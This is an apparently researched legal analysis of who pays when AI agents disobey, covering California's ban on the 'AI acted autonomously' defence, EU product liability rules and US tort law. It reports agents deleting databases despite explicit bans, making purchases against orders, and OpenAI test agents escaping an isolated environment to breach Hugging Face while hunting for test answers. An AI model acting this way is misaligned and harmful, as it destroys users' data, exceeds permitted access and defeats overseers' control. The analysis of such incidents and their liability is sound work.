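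The group did not decide whether this outcome is acceptable. It suggested considering what each company had disclosed, who profits from the agent and how far users could reasonably rely on it. Company Y and the developer earn money from the agent and Z does not, which is a reason to make the companies pay. Some members saw advantages in strict liability, or in having one company pay the victim first. Legislatures would probably have to introduce such a rule. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

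### California's ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If a rental firm sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, this rule would apply to Anthropic, Anysphere and PocketOS itself.

The section does not make anyone automatically liable. The claimant must still prove a duty, a breach and a loss, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In Alice's case, Company Y could not argue that it is not responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments rely on much the same facts, and as of early December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on the difference between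 them.

Comparative fault means a court divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose Z lost $300,000 and a California jury put 50% of the blame on Company Y, 30% on the model developer and 20% on Z for weak security. Z would recover $240,000. California makes each careless defendant liable for all of a victim's recoverable financial loss, so Z could collect the full $240,000 from the developer, which would then have to seek Company Y's share itself. This rule helps victims when the agent provider is a small start-up and the developer is rich. If the jury found that nobody had been careless, Z would receive nothing.

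### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week (Fortune, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own system, which had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had been testing experimental models' cybersecurity skills, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

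OpenAI's agents broke a limit the company had set, which counts as disobedience even though the limit was a technical barrier and not a typed instruction. OpenAI was both the model developer and the operator, so it had no customer to blame.

Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's account unless OpenAI meant its own customers. There is no known public figure for what Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs. According to Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, the agents also reached a customer's environment hosted through another company, Modal Labs. Modal said its own infrastructure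 was not compromised.

Hugging Face would have a much better negligence claim than Z. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that earlier signals could have prevented the breach. OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Those admissions would help Hugging Face prove that OpenAI could have foreseen an escape, that continuing was careless and that stopping would have avoided the loss. Hugging Face would not need to explain why the models disobeyed, because it could base its claim on what OpenAI's staff did after they noticed the escapes.

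Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to. He asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences, and for complete records of what the agents had done. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. On 31 July Delangue described the talks as "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court.

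As of early December 2026, OpenAI was not known to have paid Hugging Face or transferred any computing power to it. The $100 million was a request for help with future defences, so it does not indicate the size of the loss.

### The September lawsuit and computer-misuse law

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST was not the target of the attack, but it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that it had to divert work and resources to respond. It wants an injunction barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization.

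LASST also accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system. LASST cites section 1714.46 to block the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

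A hacked company could avoid much of the argument about pure economic loss by suing under California's computer-misuse law, which lets the owner of a computer system recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered it.

The difficulty is proving knowledge. OpenAI could argue that it had tried to keep its agents isolated, so it didn't knowingly enter a system they accessed. Section 1714.46 may not defeat this argument, because the claimant has to prove knowledge in the first place. LASST argues that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out. According to Lotz, LASST points to OpenAI's alleged decision to disable safeguards and give the agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. A company that had taken its agents' limits more seriously would be harder to sue on this basis.

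The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intent. Law firms quoted by the Independent Tribune said that no court had decided how to determine intent when an AI program causes the intrusion. In the closest ruling, on 5 August 2026, a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the Act with its claim that agents made by the AI company Perplexity had covertly accessed customers' private Amazon accounts.

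*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned agents acting for human users, whereas no Hugging Face user had sent OpenAI's agents. The ruling also assessed Amazon's chances of winning and did not finally decide the case. It gives little guidance on an agent that logs in to an account after its user has told it to stay out, because the website and the user might then both object.

### California's complaint and the missing compensation

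California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before it. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

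No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address it, including by publishing technical reports and strengthening safeguards. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios, so other states may sue too.

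Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay restitution. He also seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. California's courts decide case by case what counts as one violation. The maximum total penalty would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $3.5 million if it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. Either sum is small for OpenAI, so the orders to change its practices and the claim for profits are probably the greater threat.

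Both lawsuits could succeed without covering Hugging Face's costs. Civil penalties go to public funds. Restitution under the Unfair Competition Law returns money or property that the defendant obtained from someone, but Hugging Face spent its money on cleaning up, not on anything it bought from OpenAI. PYMNTS wrote that the hacked company "pays for the cleanup". To recover that money, Hugging Face may need to bring its own claim or reach a settlement.

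## What the EU's new product liability rules cover

New EU rules on defective products apply to AI agents released on or after 9 December 2026. A private person who loses files to a defective agent will be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and no contract term can cap the amount. Companies cannot claim under the rules, so the rules would not have helped PocketOS, SaaStr or Hugging Face. The rules also do not cover work data, misspent money or leaked personal information.

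The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985. A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and several are late. The passage that best fits disobedient agents is a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that come before the binding articles and explain their purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

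### Software as a product

Lawyers argued for years about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on the supplier's servers, so it covers an agent that people use through a web browser. It also covers an agent on a free plan if the supplier offers it in the course of business. The directive treats the providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

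Information does not count as a product under the new rules. The Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021), under the old directive, that a newspaper containing harmful health advice was not a defective product. If a chatbot suggests a command that wipes a disk and the user runs it, the supplier can argue that it provided only information. That argument is much weaker if an agent runs the command itself.

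Volunteers who publish free open-source software outside any business are exempt. But a company that builds their model into a commercial agent is liable for the model's defects.

### Who can claim, and for what damage

Only natural persons, not companies, can claim. They do not need a contract, so a stranger harmed by someone else's agent has the same right as the agent's user. An insurer that has compensated the victim can take over the claim.

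Article 6 covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. It now also covers the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for work. The new rules drop the old €500 threshold for property damage (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

The rules cover property that someone uses both privately and for work, but not data used for both. A freelance translator's laptop is covered if the translator also watches films on it. A spreadsheet that tracks both household bills and freelance income is not covered, because any professional use excludes data. The European Parliament and Council made this distinction to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

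Once the damage qualifies, the manufacturer must pay for all the financial losses that result from it.

### Whether ignoring an instruction is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is safety rather than fitness for use. An agent that writes in English after its user asked for French works badly but puts nobody's files at risk, whereas one that deletes family photographs after its user told it to delete nothing destroys something the directive protects. Ignoring an instruction can therefore show a defect when the instruction was there to prevent harm, but it is not a defect in itself.

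Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Liability is probably narrower than this wording suggests, because Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect. The recital also mainly concerns products that learn or gain features after release, so it fits an agent that remembers and adapts to earlier sessions better than the many AI models that do not change between updates. At the least, it makes it hard for a supplier to escape liability by arguing that nobody programmed or predicted the harmful behaviour.

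The court has to decide how much safety the public is entitled to expect, which may be more than people have learned to expect. A supplier may therefore not escape liability by arguing again that everyone knows agents make mistakes. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so Anthropic's warning about its agents' actions would count for less here than in a contract dispute between businesses. The directive also allows for foreseeable lapses of attention, which may help a user who clicked "approve" without reading the command.

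Much will depend on how often an agent disobeys. If it ignores a ban on deleting files once in 10,000 times, and a million users each give it that ban once a day, it will break the ban about 100 times a day. Drivers would not accept brakes that failed once in 10,000 uses. The supplier could reply that a written instruction, unlike pressure on a brake pedal, is open to interpretation, and that the public cannot be entitled to perfect obedience when no known model obeys every time.

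This reply is reasonable when the instruction was vague or given hours earlier in a long session, but weak when the agent ignores a stop button or a setting that requires confirmation, because ordinary software can enforce both without relying on the model's judgement. A product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, also counts as less safe if it fails to do so, and a claimant could try to apply this rule to a feature that blocks deletions. A supplier takes more legal risk if it relies entirely on the model to respect a ban on deletion.

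A judgment that one version of an agent is defective might help other users of that version, since they all use the same model. A court may treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recital that allows this concerns products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, so an assistant that sorts files may not qualify. A claimant also cannot prove a defect merely by showing that the supplier later released a better version.

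### Which companies are liable

The agent provider is liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. The model developer is liable as a component manufacturer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Where both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. If Cursor had deleted a consumer's photographs, the consumer could have claimed compensation from Anthropic under these rules, even without a contract with Anthropic.

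As a component manufacturer, Anthropic would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the design of Anysphere's product or from Anysphere's instructions. It could argue, for example, that Anysphere gave the model too much access or left out a confirmation step. Anysphere could not avoid the victim's claim by arguing that the model was defective, because a manufacturer is liable for the components it builds into its product.

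A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses this point for businesses that resell agents. An operator that only uses an agent is not a manufacturer, but it can become one by building an agent for its own use or by changing a bought agent so much that the law treats it as a new product.

When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, which a court might treat as importers. If the victim cannot identify any liable company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within one month of the victim's request.

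### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. To help with this, Article 9 requires courts to order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant may have to compile documents for the case and present them so that a layperson can follow them. Belgium's government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules on producing documents, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

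In a case about a disobedient agent, useful evidence would include the session log, the provider's standing instructions and any tests of how often the agent broke similar rules. It is less certain that a claimant could have an expert rerun the task on the same model, as the cloud provider in Alice's case would have needed. Disclosure must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, so a court might prefer to have a neutral expert run the test on the defendant's systems.

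Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations, although the defendant can rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The supplier withholds the session log |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | Defect | The agent lacks a logging function that the law requires |
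| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The agent empties a folder it was only supposed to read |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this damage | Causal link | A deletion block fails and files disappear |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The claimant would have to explain the model's inner workings |

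The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A malfunction is almost as obvious when a log shows the instruction "do not delete anything" followed by a deletion. The supplier would probably argue that the instruction was ambiguous, or that the agent had lost track of it in a long session, though making the second argument seems closer to admitting the malfunction than rebutting it.

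The last presumption is well suited to AI. The recitals give machine learning as a reason why proof may be too difficult, and the claimant has to argue that this difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. An EU consumer may therefore need to show only that a defect was likely, without identifying the fault in the model.

### Defences and contract terms

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that its product probably had no defect when it was released. It cannot use this defence if the defect was caused by software it still controls, including updates. Most agents run on the supplier's servers or update themselves, so their suppliers can rarely use this defence.

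Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant. Because the defence depends on whether the defect could be discovered, a supplier cannot succeed just by proving that no known method makes a model obey every time. Agents that ignore explicit bans have been in the news since at least July 2025, so a supplier would need to argue that a particular fault was undiscoverable. If the supplier keeps control of the agent after release, the fault must have remained undiscoverable throughout that period too.

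A manufacturer is also exempt if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Even if the attack on Hugging Face had destroyed a private person's files, OpenAI could have relied on this exemption because it was still testing the models, unless a court decided that it had put them into service in the EU.

Victims can lose some or all of their compensation through their own fault, for example by failing to install an update. A manufacturer might make the same argument against someone who kept no backup. An outsider's actions do not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so a victim could still recover full compensation from the manufacturer if a criminal's hidden instructions exploited a security defect in the agent.

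Article 15 prevents contracts and national laws from limiting what the manufacturer owes the injured person, so the American suppliers' "as is" clauses and liability caps, which can be as low as $100, have no effect on these claims. But the article protects only the injured person. If Alice's assistant wiped a neighbour's photographs and Anthropic had to pay the neighbour, Article 15 would not stop Anthropic from demanding the money from Alice under the indemnity in its consumer terms. To resist that demand, she would have to rely on the law on unfair terms.

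A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release.

### Four losses

| Loss | Can the victim claim? | Is the damage on the list? | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's production database | No, a company is not a natural person | No, the data is for work | None |
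| A consumer's private photographs | Yes | Yes, as private data | Recovery costs, and possibly more under national law |
| A consumer's money, spent against orders | Yes | No, it is pure economic loss | None |
| A stranger's leaked data | Yes | No, unless the leak causes a recognised illness | Usually none |

The owner of the production database cannot claim under these rules, because it is not a natural person and the data it lost was business data. A sole trader is a natural person and may sue, but still cannot recover the cost of lost business data. The drivers who found no booking at the rental counter after the PocketOS deletion were also natural persons, but if they had to pay more for another car, that would be pure economic loss, which the rules do not cover.

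The lost photographs qualify, but the compensation may be small. If the consumer can restore them from a backup at no cost, there may be no financial loss to compensate. If a specialist recovers them for €900, the manufacturer owes €900. If they can't be recovered, the loss is mainly sentimental, because holiday photographs have almost no market value. The directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law. German law generally allows it only in specified cases, such as bodily injury, so a German family could prove its whole case and still receive almost nothing. French courts award it more readily.

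The consumer whose agent bought a $2,000 chair against orders cannot claim under the directive, because no property or data was damaged. Banks have begun to warn customers about such losses. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase told customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

Whether a consumer can recover a loss under the directive depends on how it happened, not on its size. In the earlier example of the French consumer, an agent deleted the only copy of the key to a digital wallet holding $300,000. The consumer has a good argument for recovering the whole sum, because the key was private data and its destruction cut off access to the money. If the agent had instead sent the $300,000 to a stranger, the consumer would have no claim under the directive, because the agent would have destroyed no data.

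The directive distinguishes leaking data from destroying it, since leaked data is still intact. Victims of a leak can seek compensation, including for distress, under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, if its rules were breached. In Alice's case, the people whose files became public could try to claim from the cloud provider, Z. Z would avoid paying if it had complied with the regulation, and its industry-standard security would help it show this. It is unclear whether Company Y, which built the assistant, is responsible under the GDPR for data its product was never meant to access. Any money that identity thieves then take from the victims is pure economic loss under the product liability directive.

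### Agents released before 9 December

The new directive originally applied to products released "after 9 December 2026", which excluded that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not list lost data as a separate kind of damage. If an agent released in October 2026 deletes a consumer's photographs in January 2027, the consumer may therefore have no claim under the new rules.

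If an update substantially modifies the agent, the law treats the result as a new product released on the day of the update. An AI system's continuous learning can have the same effect. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

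A January update that fixes a spelling error in a menu would leave the October agent under the old rules. An update that lets a writing assistant delete files and make payments would probably bring it under the new ones. Replacing the model with a more capable one is harder to classify, because the supplier could argue that it had always planned the upgrade and had assessed the risks. A manufacturer that wrote a very broad risk assessment in 2026 might therefore keep its agent under the old law for longer. But a court may not accept that the manufacturer foresaw a specific new danger just because it mentioned future upgrades in general terms.

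The meaning of "released" is also somewhat unclear for an agent that runs on the supplier's servers. For physical goods, the relevant date under EU law is when each individual item reached the market, so a kettle first sold in January falls under the new rules even if its design is years old. A hosted agent has no separate copy for each customer. Someone who signs up in January could argue that the supplier is providing a new product, and the supplier could answer that the same product has been available since October.

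### Which countries have adopted the rules

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished changing their laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since joined the countries that have finished. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a parliamentary vote for 8 October, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the bill had passed. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

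The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian consumer cannot rely on the directive directly against an agent provider. Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and a consumer who loses money because of the delay might be able to sue the state. German consumers, by contrast, can claim for lost data from 9 December, as *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports.

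Most of the rules must be the same in every EU country, but countries may restrict the development-risk defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so a Finnish victim can recover even in that case. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Hungary limits it for medicines, which does not affect AI agents. Luxembourg excluded it under the 1985 directive and may keep that exclusion.

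Finland and Sweden also proposed making it easier to presume a defect when proof is difficult. Reed Smith points out that the directive does not expressly allow this variation, so suppliers may challenge it in court.

### What national fault law has to cover

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Liability under the directive would still have required fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI did. Companies could have used the directive, and it covered more than injury and damage to property or private data.

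Without it, national fault law alone must deal with careless operators, harm during internal testing and most business losses outside a contract, and the results vary widely by country. The French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, and this can include pure economic loss. The main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so a business that has lost only income usually cannot claim under it. German courts have treated deleting data as damage to the disk that stored it, which helps a company with its own server more than one that rents cloud storage, as PocketOS did.

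A firm in PocketOS's position would therefore have a better chance of suing the model developer in France than in Germany. In both countries it would have to prove carelessness and causation without the presumptions that the new directive gives consumers.

The European Parliament is divided over whether to fill this gap. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the EU already had a full set of rules in its AI Act, which regulates how companies develop and use AI.

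### AI Act fines do not compensate victims

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and seek fines against them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, described these powers in an interview in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). A fine may discourage a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but the money goes to public funds. The AI Act gives a person or company harmed by an agent no right to damages, so Kokalari's answer does not settle who pays for the harm.

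A breach of the Act can still help some victims, because a court must presume that a product was defective if the developer broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. But this presumption helps only people who can already claim under the product liability directive, such as the owner of the photographs. The EU has also delayed a core part of the Act, according to Stanciuc, and victims cannot rely on a requirement before it applies.

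German law may offer companies another route, because breaching a statute intended to protect individuals can support a claim for pure economic loss. Lawyers disagree about which duties in the AI Act qualify, and a company would have to persuade a court that the duty was meant to protect businesses like its own from losing money.

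## What product liability covers in the United States

In the United States, a company can sue over a defective product, which it cannot do under the EU's new directive. But neither companies nor consumers can usually recover purely financial loss this way, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as purely financial loss. Product liability is mostly state law, so results vary. As of early December 2026, there was no known product liability ruling on a disobedient agent.

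### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, a buyer whose product fails and costs them money must rely on the contract, unless the product also injured someone or damaged something else. In an early case, *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), a truck bounced so violently that its owner could not use it properly for his haulage business. The California Supreme Court let him keep an award of about $21,000 for his payments on the truck and lost profits, but only because White Motor had given a written warranty. The court explained that strict liability did not cover a product that merely failed to meet the buyer's business needs.

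The US Supreme Court adopted the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Turbines on four supertankers had broken down and damaged only themselves, and the companies chartering the ships wanted repair costs and lost income. The court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to stop a commercial product from damaging itself. It feared that otherwise "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". Most states follow a similar rule.

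The court assumed that commercial buyers could negotiate a warranty or a lower price, which was plausible for companies that charter supertankers. Most states also apply the rule to a small firm that clicks "accept" on a $200 subscription and has no power to negotiate. The firm must sue under the contract, which caps liability at $2,400.

The main exception is damage to other property. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank, and the Supreme Court treated the net and skiff that its first owner had added as separate from the boat. PocketOS's database was likewise separate from Cursor. Lemkin's case is less clear because he built his app and database on Replit's platform. Replit could argue that its product had damaged only itself, and Lemkin could answer that his records were other property, like the net.

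Fraud is another exception in many states. In 2004 the California Supreme Court let a helicopter maker sue a supplier that had issued false certificates for its clutches. An agent provider that knowingly lied about a safety setting could face a similar claim.

California also sometimes allows a claim for financial loss when the defendant's work was meant to benefit a particular third party. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), the court let a restaurant sue a contractor whose slow renovation had kept the restaurant from doing business. This rule might help a firm if someone built a custom agent for it, but is unlikely to help the millions of people who use a standard agent.

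### Whether deleted data is damaged property

If deleted data counts as damaged property, the owner can claim for the deletion and usually for the income lost because of it. In the earlier $300,000 example, the operator could then seek the $50,000 of repairs and the $250,000 of missed revenue. If the data does not count as damaged property, the operator may get nothing in tort.

Much of the case law on lost data comes from insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona decided that a power cut had physically damaged computers because it wiped programming from their memory and they no longer worked as before. Three years later, a California appeals court reached the opposite result in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance Co.*, where human error had destroyed a company's database, because it considered the data to be information with no physical existence. Both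 courts were interpreting policies that covered physical loss, so neither decision settles what counts as property in a tort claim.

*Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995) is closer to a claim over an agent. A pharmacy lost data when its computer system failed, and it sued for negligence. A federal appeals court, applying Missouri law, treated the loss as commercial and rejected the claim. An operator can reasonably argue that this is out of date, since a firm may now own little of value except data, but cannot count on winning.

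### Whether an agent is a product

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law, defines a product mainly as a tangible object but also includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have long separated products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. But the court suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. In 2020, another appeals court refused to treat an algorithm that helped judges decide on bail as a product.

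The leading ruling on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become dependent on the chatbot app Character.AI. The company argued that software could not be a product. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design-defect claim proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations were possible only because of alleged defects in the app's design. The judge also said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, according to the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

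Character Technologies has since settled, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this one might offer claimants "false hope".

The court in *Garcia* followed the approach of a federal court in California that was handling lawsuits over social media addiction, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) explains. Both courts looked at how particular features worked instead of asking whether all software is a product. In similar lawsuits, a state judge in Los Angeles had rejected the product liability claims in 2023 but allowed negligence claims. Courts have let claimants pursue product liability claims over ride-hailing apps, according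 to Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads*.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla's driving software, Autopilot, defective after a fatal crash. The jurors put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver, who had looked away to find his phone. They ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The result may not carry over to AI agents, because Autopilot came in a car, which is plainly a product, and the crash killed someone.

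As in the EU, a supplier can hardly claim that an agent that deletes a database only provided information. The type of loss is a harder problem for the claimant. Garcia's son died, but a disobedient agent usually harms data and income, so a court could accept that the agent is a product and still dismiss the claim under the economic loss rule.

*Garcia* also bears on companies such as Anthropic that supply the model inside someone else's agent. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats the liability of such suppliers as one of the case's main questions. Google had allegedly helped integrate its models into Character.AI, and the judge found that its "considerable level of involvement" supported a claim against it as a component maker, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling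 and said it had not designed or managed the app. Anthropic could argue that it is much less involved when it only sells access to its model. The claimant would then have to prove that the model itself was defective.

### Disobedience as a design defect

A product can be defective because of how the maker built one item, how it designed them all, or what it failed to warn about. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, however careful it was. Courts are more likely to treat an agent's disobedience as a design problem, because the developer can argue that every customer uses the same model and that it meant to release that model. An operator might still argue that disobedience is a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended to build an obedient agent and failed.

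In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The court weighs the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the alternative's added cost and any loss of usefulness. Texas, where Anysphere's business customers must sue, requires by statute a safer alternative design that was feasible when the product left the maker's control.

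California law is more favorable to claimants. If the claimant shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The claimant can instead try to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, although courts may consider an AI model too technical for that test.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks but deletes files despite an explicit ban in 40 of every 10,000 sessions. A claimant could propose several alternative designs.

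| Alternative | Banned deletions per 10,000 sessions | Reduction | Tasks completed | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival model A | 25 | 38% | 90% | Weak, because the deletion would probably have happened anyway |
| Rival model B | 4 | 90% | 88% | Strong |
| Rival model C | 4 | 90% | 50% | Weak, because the agent would be much less useful |
| Same model, with a confirmation step | 1 | 98% | 90%, but more slowly | Strongest |

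The claimant must show that the alternative would more likely than not have prevented the loss. If the only evidence is how often each model disobeys, the alternative must disobey less than half as often, and Model A does not meet that test.

The claimant also needs enough tests. In 500 sessions, the agent would break the ban about twice on average, with roughly a one in seven chance of not breaking it at all. In 10,000 sessions, the difference between the agent's 40 breaches and the rival's four would be clear, but those runs cost money. The rival must also have existed when the supplier released its agent. A safer model that came out six months later would not prove that the supplier could have built one in time.

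A confirmation step is easier to prove because ordinary software can enforce it and an expert can explain it to a jury. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) prefers such evidence because a court can check whether an agent had a confirmation step more easily than it can judge a model's output. Yao would require confirmation before any act that is irreversible, affects third parties, or has serious financial or legal consequences, and would let courts draw conclusions against a supplier that failed to keep proper logs.

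The step must cover the route the agent took. Cursor deleted PocketOS's data by sending a command to Railway, so a feature that asked only before deleting files on the user's computer would not have prevented the loss. The supplier might also show that it offered a suitable step and the operator turned it off. Yao would count an informed choice to do so against the operator, but would not accept one general permission as consent to every serious act. If the supplier added the step after the loss, federal evidence rules would stop the claimant from citing the change as proof of a defect. The claimant could still cite it to show that the step was feasible, if the supplier disputed its feasibility.

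### Missing warnings

A supplier can also be liable if it failed to warn of a foreseeable risk and a reasonable warning would have prevented the harm. Suppliers of agents already warn their customers, and they have no duty to warn of dangers obvious to users.

The claim is stronger if the supplier knew of a specific risk but gave only a vague warning. If its own tests had shown one forbidden deletion in every 250 sessions, a notice that the agent "may make mistakes" might be inadequate. The operator would still have to persuade the court that it would have acted on a better warning, for instance by withholding access to live data. Some states presume this, but California does not.

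Under the Restatement, a maker that could reasonably have designed a product without a danger generally can't just warn about it instead. This matters to third parties, who never see the warning.

### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Sometimes a claimant need not identify the fault. The Restatement lets a jury infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not caused solely by something else. In 2013 a federal judge in California allowed a claim against Toyota on this basis. The car had allegedly accelerated by itself, and the driver's experts could not identify the exact software error.

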